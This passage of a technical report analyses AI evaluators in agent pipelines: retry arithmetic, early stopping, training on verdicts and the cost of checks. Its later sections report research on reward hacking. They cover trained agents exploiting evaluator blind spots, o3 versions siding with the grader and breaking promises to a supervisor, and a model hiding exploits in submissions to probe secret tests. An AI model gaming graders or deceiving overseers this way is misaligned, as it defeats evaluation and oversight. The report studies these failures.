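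Removing every false rejection can at most double the ratio for an evaluator that already accepts half of the correct work, while reducing false acceptances can raise it without limit. For all five of this agent's results to be correct in 90% of runs, an evaluator that rejects 20% of correct work can accept at most about 4% of failed work. None of the *AJ-Bench* evaluators with published error rates comes close to that. SAURON's false acceptance rate of 3% is low enough, but it applies to single criteria.

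The *AJ-Bench* search rates also apply to single items in an answer. A subtask that asks for several items gives the evaluator several chances to make a mistake, so the error rates for the whole subtask could be quite different.

### When errors repeat

The calculation assumes that all subtasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of them and 45% on the other half, which still averages 70%. With GPT-5 mini's tools, the share of fully correct runs then falls from 55% to 47%. The share of accepted results that are wrong also rises from 11% on the first attempt to 19% on the fourth, because by then most of the easy subtasks have passed and the hard ones remain.

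The evaluator's errors can repeat too. Suppose GPT-5 mini's 41% false rejection rate comes from always rejecting the correct answer on 41% of subtasks and never doing so on the rest. On that 41%, only a wrong answer can pass, and one does after about 19 attempts on average. All five results would then be correct in 5% of runs, fewer than with no evaluator.

That case is extreme, but evaluator errors tend to persist. When Sheshanarayana and Goli showed judges the same incomplete record again, the judges recovered at most a third of their lost verdicts. Errors may repeat less often when an agent retries, because the evaluator has new work to judge, but a judge that doesn't recognise a valid method will probably reject it each time.

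Errors that the agent and the evaluator share limit accuracy. If both rely on the same wrong web page for one subtask in ten, the evaluator will accept the wrong answer each time. Even if everything else goes perfectly, a run with five subtasks will then be fully correct at most 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Retries won't raise that limit, and neither will a second evaluator that finds the same page.

Feedback could make retries more likely to succeed than first attempts, and the formulas would then underestimate the pipeline's performance. This depends on the quality of the feedback. In Andrade and colleagues' web-browsing tests, only the two-step judge's feedback helped.

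### When attempts run out

Most pipelines limit the number of attempts. In the next table, the agent gets three attempts at each of five subtasks, and the run stops if none of the three passes. We again assume that the subtasks are equally hard and that errors are independent.

| Outcome of the run | GPT-5 mini, text only | GPT-5 mini, tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes with everything correct | 20% | 24% |
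| Finishes with at least one error | 45% | 20% |
| Stops without finishing | 35% | 56% |

With this limit, tools barely increase the number of fully correct runs. They mainly stop runs that would have finished with an unnoticed error. This is a large benefit if a person can take over the stopped run, but a much smaller one otherwise.

The pipeline could also continue with the last attempt even though the evaluator rejected it. In this example, 54% of the work that the tool-using evaluator rejects is correct, because the agent is usually right and the evaluator rejects so much good work. Continuing would raise the share of fully correct runs from 24% to 40%, but every run would finish, and the other 60% would contain an error. A pipeline that does this should at least mark the result as unaccepted.

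### What resampling experiments found

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how far a weak model can get by retrying until its work passes. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests acted as the evaluator, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. They assumed that every correct program passes the original tests, so the evaluator's only errors were accepting incorrect programs.

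Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

A weak model can't catch up with a strong one by retrying if

P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct | passed the tests)

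The right-hand side is C, and retrying doesn't raise it. Several models in the study couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false acceptances also rose steeply as the number of attempts increased, for the same reason as in the example with easy and hard subtasks. The rise was much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

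They also calculated how many attempts to allow when a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. For some models, when the harm was greater still, it was better not to try at all.

The same reasoning applies to a single subtask. If a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, accepted work has a positive expected value only when

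C > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, more than 80% of accepted work has to be correct. GPT-5 mini reaches 79% without tools and 89% with them.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and tests written by people. Current models would solve most of these problems on the first attempt. But the limit on retrying is mathematical, so it applies to any evaluator that sometimes accepts failed work.

### Stopping a failing run early

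A pipeline can save more effort by stopping a failing attempt before the agent finishes. Some evaluators give a score after every step, and the simplest rule is to stop when the score drops below a threshold. But a long run gives the score many chances to drop. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the rule will stop about 40% of successful runs.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, replace this rule with a statistical test that stays valid however many steps the agent takes. After step t, the test compares two probabilities of the scores so far:

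Mₜ = P(scores so far | run will fail) / P(scores so far | run will succeed)

A simple classifier, trained on past runs with known outcomes, estimates the ratio. Suppose 70% of past runs succeeded, and after three steps the classifier puts the current run's chance of success at 40%. Then

M₃ = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 3.5

These scores are 3.5 times as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed. The system stops the run if M ever exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold at a level that M ever exceeded in only a few of a separate group of past successful runs.

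The method caps the false rejection rate, but there is a small chance that the cap fails because the past runs were unrepresentative. With the researchers' settings, a 10% cap requires at least 49 successful runs just to set the threshold. They found that a few hundred past runs were enough in practice.

The table shows their results on HotpotQA with the cap set at 40%. The last column is the ratio (1 − r)/a from the odds formula, calculated from the first two.

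| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | (1 − r)/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score below a threshold | 60% | 84% | 2.5 |
| Raw score, threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% | 1.4 |
| M, theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% | 3.7 |
| E-valuator: M, threshold set from past runs | 31% | 78% | 3.1 |

The two rules that use M have better ratios than the two that use the raw score, so most of the benefit seems to come from using the whole sequence of scores. E-valuator has a slightly lower ratio than the rule with the theoretical threshold, but the latter exceeded the cap. The comparison is only approximate because the rules differ in strictness.

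On a set of maths problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator cut token use by 16%, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues leave restarting the stopped runs to future work. Restarts could recover some of the lost accuracy but would use up some of the saved tokens.

The cap limits false rejections, but false acceptances usually affect the final result more, as the earlier calculation shows. The researchers note that a developer can reverse the test to cap the share of failing runs it misses. Either guarantee covers only runs similar to the past ones, so a developer who changes the agent has to collect new runs and set the threshold again.

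### Using verdicts to train the agents

Verdicts can also affect future runs if developers use them for training. The simplest way is to train a model to imitate the work that the evaluator accepted. At the error rates in the first table, 21% of the examples GPT-5 mini accepts would be wrong if it judged without tools, and 11% if it used them.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces many attempts, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The reward can depend only on the final result or include a *process reward* for intermediate steps, such as 1 point for each subtask the evaluator accepts.

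Xu and colleagues tested both on the network that selects agents in EvoMAS. The update is roughly

change ∝ U × (direction that makes this run's choices more likely)

where U is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In their main experiments they used only this final reward, because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's judgment. But if every run in a batch fails, every U is 0 and the network learns nothing. Process rewards avoid this by giving credit for a completed subtask even when the final answer is wrong.

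Adding process rewards made no difference on GAIA Level 1, the easiest level, but raised the success rate on Level 2 from 14.2% to 28.6%, probably from two correct answers to four. On two much harder sets, GAIA Level 3 and BrowserComp, the system solved test tasks only with process rewards. Each of these two sets had 16 training tasks and four test tasks, and the reported score is the best one reached during training.

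The results are weak evidence that process rewards help when final successes are very rare. Xu and colleagues also used the process reward at test time, so some of the gain may have come from better decisions during the run rather than from training. They didn't measure how often the evaluator's verdicts were wrong.

### Why random errors do limited damage in training

Suppose a way of working succeeds with probability q, and the evaluator's errors are random, with the same rates for every kind of work. Its average reward is

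R = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − r − a)

As long as a + r is less than 1, a better way of working earns a higher reward. Errors shrink the differences in reward, so training takes longer, but they don't change which method earns more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the factor J = 1 − r − a to measure how far a checker is from guessing. For a judge that lacks the decisive evidence, a + r = 1 and J is zero, so the agent can't learn anything from its verdicts.

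By this measure, tools improve both evaluators from the first table, raising J from 0.23 to 0.41 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.30 to 0.47 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Tools barely changed how often the work DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted was correct, but if its errors were random, they would make its verdicts a considerably stronger training signal.

Experiments with artificial errors support this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks while varying both error rates, and measured the best score each run reached on unit tests. The score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.851 at 40%, but only 0.781 at 50%, where verdicts carry no information about correctness. Nearly all of these figures come from a single run each, so small differences between them mean little.

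### Why training magnifies systematic errors

A systematic error is one that the agent can trigger reliably. The meaningless code that fooled the early verifier in *Gaia2* is an example.

An invented example shows how such an error grows. At first, 70% of an agent's attempts are correct, 25% are ordinary failures and 5% are failures that use a trick. The evaluator accepts 60% of the correct attempts, 20% of the ordinary failures and 90% of the failures that use a trick. Each round of training scales each type's share of the attempts in proportion to its acceptance rate.

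| Training round | Attempts accepted | Attempts actually correct | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| 2 | 63% | 83% | 76% |
| 5 | 71% | 65% | 90% |
| 10 | 84% | 20% | 90% |

Training helps at first because it removes ordinary failures. But the ratio of the trick to correct work grows by a factor of 1.5 (90/60) each round, and after ten rounds the trick accounts for 80% of attempts. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the agent was improving throughout.

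The evaluator hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate rises from 32% to 90% because the trained agent produces mainly failures that the evaluator can't detect. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far below the rate after training, so developers need to measure it again on the trained agent's work, using labels that don't come from the same evaluator.

The same calculation works for any feature of the agent's output. If z measures a feature, such as a confident tone, and R is the reward, the average of z changes in each round by

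Δz̄ = Cov(R, z) / R̄

This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Cov(R, z) is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the feature tend to earn more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action showed the trait, it couldn't spread.

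Surface cues could spread even with an accurate evaluator if careful work tends to have more headings or a more confident tone. A judge that favours those cues strengthens their correlation with passing verdicts. Later judges can then infer less from the cues, because failed work has them too.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in training rewards, concludes that the harm depends less on the number of errors than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. False acceptances that the model could exploit made progress stall or collapse, while random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic errors that the model couldn't trigger had a gradual or limited effect. The review describes the evidence as strong in a narrow range of settings and thin elsewhere.

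Giving an evaluator tools changes which tricks work on it and probably reduces their number. An agent can't fool an evaluator that reads the database by claiming to have saved a record, but it might learn to create a record that satisfies the check without doing the task, like the agent that renamed a colleague. An evaluator with tools that works well on an untrained agent could therefore still fail after the agent is trained.

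### Agents that learn what the evaluator rewards

In the invented example, the agent drifts towards a trick without working out what the evaluator rewards. A more capable model might work this out and act on it, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards good work.

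In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers measured how reward-seeking the model was by how much the copies' behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

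The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's. In early tests that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the user.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Choices between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

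The researchers then tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A test that rewarded honesty would have made it look like the better model.

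The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In one coding-style test, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15.

For o3, the increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed in the other two. The invented documents may have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't detect, and safety training might reduce the effect. The documents described an automated code grader, so the study doesn't show that training on an EvoMAS-style evaluator's verdicts would have the same result.

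Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is a general strategy that works in many different tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, reaches a similar hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A pipeline that trains its agents on many kinds of subtask with the same evaluator provides this variety, so it may make them more likely to seek reward.

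A reward-seeking agent could also use the pipeline's retries to learn how to get bad work accepted, since each rejection and its explanation reveal something about what will pass. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the evaluation group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. The same feedback helps an honest agent correct its work, so developers have to decide how much of the evaluator's reasoning and test details to reveal.

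## What does checking with tools cost, and when is it worth it?

A check uses tokens, delays the next subtask, and may involve tool fees. If it rejects good work, it also causes an unnecessary retry. This adds up because the evaluator runs after every subtask and every retry. A tool-using evaluator may need ten or more model calls per check, while a text-only judge needs one.

### Tokens and waiting time in AgentV-RL

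*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resources used to check solutions to maths problems. Its verifier makes two passes. The forward pass follows the solution from the premises to the answer, and the backward pass starts from the answer and checks that it satisfies the problem's conditions. Either pass can run Python for calculations. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do both passes and compared it with the base model, which judges the solution in a single round.

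| Verifier | Tokens | Rounds | Tool calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2,560 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 119 |
| Forward pass only | 4,114 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 159 |
| Backward pass only | 4,235 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 164 |
| Both passes | 8,349 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 323 |

The full verifier used 3.3 times as many tokens as the base model and took 2.7 times as long. Verifications ran in batches of 128 on one A100 GPU, so a single verification would probably finish sooner. The time for both passes is the sum of their separate times, so running them in parallel might roughly halve the wait with enough hardware.

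The next table shows what the extra computation achieved, as percentages of problems solved. In the "best of 128" test, another model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. In the "one revision" test, the other model revised its solution after reading the verifier's criticism.

| Problem set | Best of 128: base | Best of 128: both passes | One revision: base | One revision: both passes |
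|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.2 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| MATH500 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 84.2 |
| Gaokao2023 (exam questions) | 51.9 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| AIME24 (competition problems) | 36.7 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 40.0 |

The gains were largest on AIME24, the competition set, though it has only 30 problems. In the best-of-128 test, the full verifier uses about 741,000 more tokens per problem than the base model (128 × 5,789). If that average holds for every set, each additional solved problem takes about 4.5 million extra tokens on AIME24, 11 million on MATH500 and 67 million on the easier GSM8K, which is about 15 times as many as on AIME24.

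Repeating a check that uses fewer tokens sometimes works as well as running a more thorough one once. On MATH500, 84.6% of problems were solved after two rounds of criticism from the base model, about the same as after one round from the full verifier. If the base model uses as many tokens to criticize a solution as to verify one, its two rounds use 5,120 tokens, compared with 8,349 for the full verifier's single round, not counting the extra revision. On Gaokao2023, however, even three rounds from the base model reached only 69.6%, well below the 75.6% from one round with the full verifier.

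Tools explain only part of these gains. The full verifier averaged just 1.6 tool calls per solution, and Zhang and colleagues report that it clearly beat the base model even without tools. The training also helped, and most of the extra tokens probably went to longer reasoning.

### What the judge costs in a shopping simulation

AgentV-RL checks short texts, but an agent's trajectory can be much longer. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) measured the cost of judging simulated shopping conversations. A model plays a customer with a hidden shopping list, and the agent searches a catalogue and fills the cart. Software reconstructs the cart from the record of tool calls and compares it with the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whatever requires understanding language, such as whether the catalogue supports the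 agent's description of a product.

The agent used an average of 417,000 tokens per conversation, the simulated customer 257,000 and the judge 90,000. The simulated customer and the judge together cost $0.59 per conversation, of which the judge's share was about $0.37, based on the median costs of its nine scoring rubrics. Half of the judge's share went to checking for unsupported claims and inappropriate tool calls, both of which require long records.

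The judge rereads the transcript for each rubric, so the compute it uses grows with the number of rubrics. Software can compare the final cart with the list without any model call. A pipeline should therefore run such checks first and skip the judge if they show that the work has failed.

Unnecessary retries can use as many tokens as the judging. The study had no retries, but if a pipeline reran the whole conversation once after each false rejection, a 22% false rejection rate would add an average of about 92,000 tokens per correct conversation (0.22 × 417,000), which is about as many as the judge uses. The token count for a single verification doesn't include these reruns.

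### A case where lookups caused more false alarms

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that looking up citations in a database helped models catch fake ones but could also make them reject many more real ones. This risk exists even though checking citations seems an ideal use of tools, because the model may not remember a paper that the database probably lists.

Their benchmark tests whether a citation's details match a real publication. It has 2,526 citations, and the main test uses 1,119 of them, 513 real and 606 fake. The real ones mostly cite papers from machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the fakes by altering real citations, such as by swapping the authors, naming the wrong conference or changing a word in the title ("Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Need"). Other fakes describe papers that don't exist.

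They tested twelve language models that judged each citation in a single call without tools. They also tested agents that could make up to five lookups per citation. These lookups went either to the databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv or through bibtex-updater, the researchers' own program, which uses fixed rules to compare a citation with several databases.

| Verifier | Fake citations accepted | Real citations rejected |
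|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's identifier (DOI) only | 78% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 16% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 3% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 2% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 1% | 43% |
| Bibtex-updater alone | 18% | 5% |

Both Claude rows come from May 2026. In September, the same model without tools accepted 8% of the fakes and rejected 16% of the real citations, so these figures can shift when a provider changes the service behind a model's name.

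The lookups removed most false acceptances, but Claude's false rejection rate more than tripled. Suppose someone checks 1,000 citations of which 2% are fake, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers. Without tools, Claude would catch about 16 of the 20 fakes and wrongly flag 124 real citations. With bibtex-updater, it would catch all 20 but wrongly flag 422 real ones. A person would have to review about 300 more false alarms to find four more fakes.

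The problem was how the models interpreted the results. No database lists every paper, so a real paper is often missing from one of them, but the models tended to reject a citation as soon as one lookup found no match. Kim and colleagues recalculated the verdicts from three of the databases using fixed rules. The false rejection rate was 73% when a citation was rejected if any database lacked it, and 5% when it was rejected only if all three did. When used alone, bibtex-updater also doesn't reject a citation because it can't find a record. It abstains, which the table counts as acceptance. But the models' instructions listed "not found" as a sign of a fake.

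Lookups worked much better on another set of 341 journal citations written by ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 alone accepted 15% of the fake citations and rejected 28% of the real ones. With bibtex-updater, those rates fell to 2.5% and 4.5%, though it gave no verdict on 22 citations. The real articles were well indexed, so the program could usually confirm them. Whether a lookup is worth doing therefore depends on how complete the source is and what the evaluator does when the lookup finds nothing.

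Free databases can also be slow. Kim and colleagues left out another checking program, HaRC, because Google Scholar blocked its requests and it kept retrying. After more than 150 seconds, it still hadn't finished checking a single citation.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a costlier check

One way to reduce the cost is *escalation*, in which a cheap judge decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive evaluator. If the cheap judge costs K₁, the expensive one costs K₂, and the cheap judge passes on a share e of the cases, the average cost per case is:

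K₁ + e × K₂

Kim and colleagues tested this on their citations. Bibtex-updater checked every citation first, at a fraction of a cent each, and passed on only the 14% or so that it couldn't classify as real or fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked these with up to five tool calls. If Claude couldn't classify a citation either, the system rejected it. The system accepted 1% of the fakes and rejected under 4% of the real citations, far better than Claude did when it used the same program on every citation. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark.

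*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied escalation between two judges that only read. JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI, returns a verdict and a probability for each possible answer but no explanation. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, with a median wait of 0.15 seconds. GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per 1,000, with a median wait of 1.89 seconds.

JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 when the answer was apparent from the text. Each chose the better response in 92.5% of the RewardBench pairs. When checking short answers against supplied evidence, JEV scored 87.3% and GPT-6 scored 88.4%. JEV did much worse than GPT-6 when it had to work out the answer, as in maths, code and logic puzzles. On JudgeBench, which has many such problems, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%.

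To combine them, Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict if its probability reached a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6's. They had JEV judge each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They set the thresholds on separate examples before running the tests in this table.

| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Passed to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
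| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (maths, science, code and instructions), 400 pairs | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, a different set of answers, 170 pairs | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On RewardBench, combining JEV and GPT-6 was more accurate than using either alone because they made different mistakes. The savings shrank on the harder sets because JEV was confident less often, but accuracy stayed close to GPT-6's. This is appropriate, since a cheap judge that often fails should send most of its cases to the more expensive one.

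Escalation saved less time than money. In a live test on 510 of the pairs from the first two rows, the median wait fell from 2.10 to 0.27 seconds, but pairs passed to GPT-6 took 2.50 seconds because both judges had to run. The slowest 5% took over 4 seconds with or without JEV. On the two harder sets at the bottom of the table, where 74% of pairs went to GPT-6, the median fell only from 1.91 to 1.87 seconds.

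The threshold has to suit the task, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing it on about 100 labelled examples of the actual work, allowing for the uncertainty of such a small sample. In their simulations, taking the cheapest threshold that seemed accurate enough lost more than two percentage points of accuracy about 45% of the time. Requiring a safety margin reduced that risk to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of task reduced it to under 1%.

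Li and colleagues did not test JEV inside agents, where the judge might have to read a long trajectory. GPT-6 also had no tools in these experiments, so escalation added reasoning but no new evidence. For a subtask that depends on outside facts, the second evaluator would need a way to look them up.

### When confidence fails as a trigger

Escalating low-confidence verdicts works only if the cheap judge is less confident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found that this condition can fail when they asked judges, without giving them a reference, whether 200 general responses contained false information. JEV was right 53.5% of the time but gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.91. GPT-5.4 was right 56.0% of the time, with an average probability of 0.96. JEV's confidence did not separate its correct verdicts from its errors (AUROC 0.498), so no confidence threshold would have helped.

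In HALLMARK, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B each had a median confidence of 0.95, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

The film subtask shows why this happens with missing facts. Suppose 10 of 100 equally well-written answers contain a wrong budget. A judge that doesn't know the true budgets will be about equally confident in all 100. A threshold that accepts confident verdicts would let all 10 errors through. A stricter threshold that sends half the answers on for checking would catch about five, no more than choosing half at random.

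Misleading presentation can also make a judge confidently wrong. On pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written, 7.9% of JEV's verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or higher were wrong, compared with 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was.

For facts outside the text, missing evidence is a better trigger for escalation. The pipeline can require a tool result or an opened source for each mandatory claim and escalate any claim that has neither, however confident the judge is. Bibtex-updater similarly abstains when it can't find a matching record for a citation. Requiring evidence won't catch a source that is wrong, so the pipeline should also check a random sample of the work that the judge confidently accepted.

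### A rule for deciding when to check further

A further check is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its expected cost. Suppose that a cheap judge has accepted a result, and let:

- w be the chance that the result is wrong
- d be the share of such errors that the further check would catch
- L be the loss avoided by catching the error now instead of later
- K be the cost of the check, including the value of the time spent waiting
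- r be the share of correct results that the check would reject
- R be the cost of each such false rejection

The check is worthwhile if:

w × d × L > K + (1 − w) × r × R

The left side is the expected loss the check avoids, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the expected cost of false rejections. R is the cost of one retry if one is enough, but repeated false rejections cost more, as the retry formula in the previous section shows.

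The rate d should describe the errors that the cheap judge misses, because two evaluators may make the same mistakes. On the full JudgeBench sample, for instance, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong, or 80%. The examples below use d = 80% with invented values for the rest: 10% of accepted results are wrong, the check costs $0.10, and it rejects 10% of correct results at a cost of $0.20 each. The expected cost of the check is then:

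$0.10 + 0.9 × 0.1 × $0.20 = $0.118

#### A cheap, reversible subtask

An agent formats a draft table that a person will read before using it. If the format is wrong, the person will notice and ask for another version, which costs $0.50 in computing and time. Checking with tools would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.04, about a third of the cost of the check, so the pipeline should accept the table after judging it by appearance.

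#### A subtask that many later steps depend on

An agent identifies a film, and 20 later subtasks use its title to find awards, reviews, contracts and so on. Each later subtask costs $0.50, so a wrong title wastes $10, not counting the harm of a wrong report. The check now avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $10 = $0.80, nearly seven times its cost. With these figures, it pays for itself once three later subtasks depend on the title.

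An action that can't be undone may justify a check even when errors are rare. If a mistaken payment would lose $500 and one payment in a thousand is wrong, a check that costs about $0.12 avoids an expected loss of $0.40. The check has to run before the agent sends the payment.

#### When a person reviews every rejection

False rejections cost much more if a person has to deal with them. If each one takes $5 of someone's time, the expected cost of the check in the film example rises to $0.55, which is still less than the $0.80 it saves. But if the check rejected 43% of correct results, as Claude did with bibtex-updater, its expected cost would be about $2.04 and it would no longer be worthwhile. It would then be better to improve how the evaluator interprets its lookups before paying for more of them.

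#### Setting a confidence threshold

The same rule gives a threshold for escalation. If the cheap judge's confidence q is the true probability that the result is correct, then w = 1 − q. Ignoring false rejections, the pipeline should check further when:

q < 1 − K / (d × L)

The threshold is 0.75 for the table and 0.9875 for the film title, so a result with a confidence of 0.9 passes for the table but needs a further check for the film title. Li and colleagues used a fixed accuracy tolerance instead of weighting each error separately, which is easier to apply but treats every error as equally serious.

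For facts missing from the judge's input, q is not a reliable estimate, so the developer has to measure w directly. One way is to run the full check on a random sample of accepted results and have a person confirm the errors it finds. If the check normally catches 80% of errors and finds 10 real ones in a sample of 100, about 12.5% of the accepted results are wrong.
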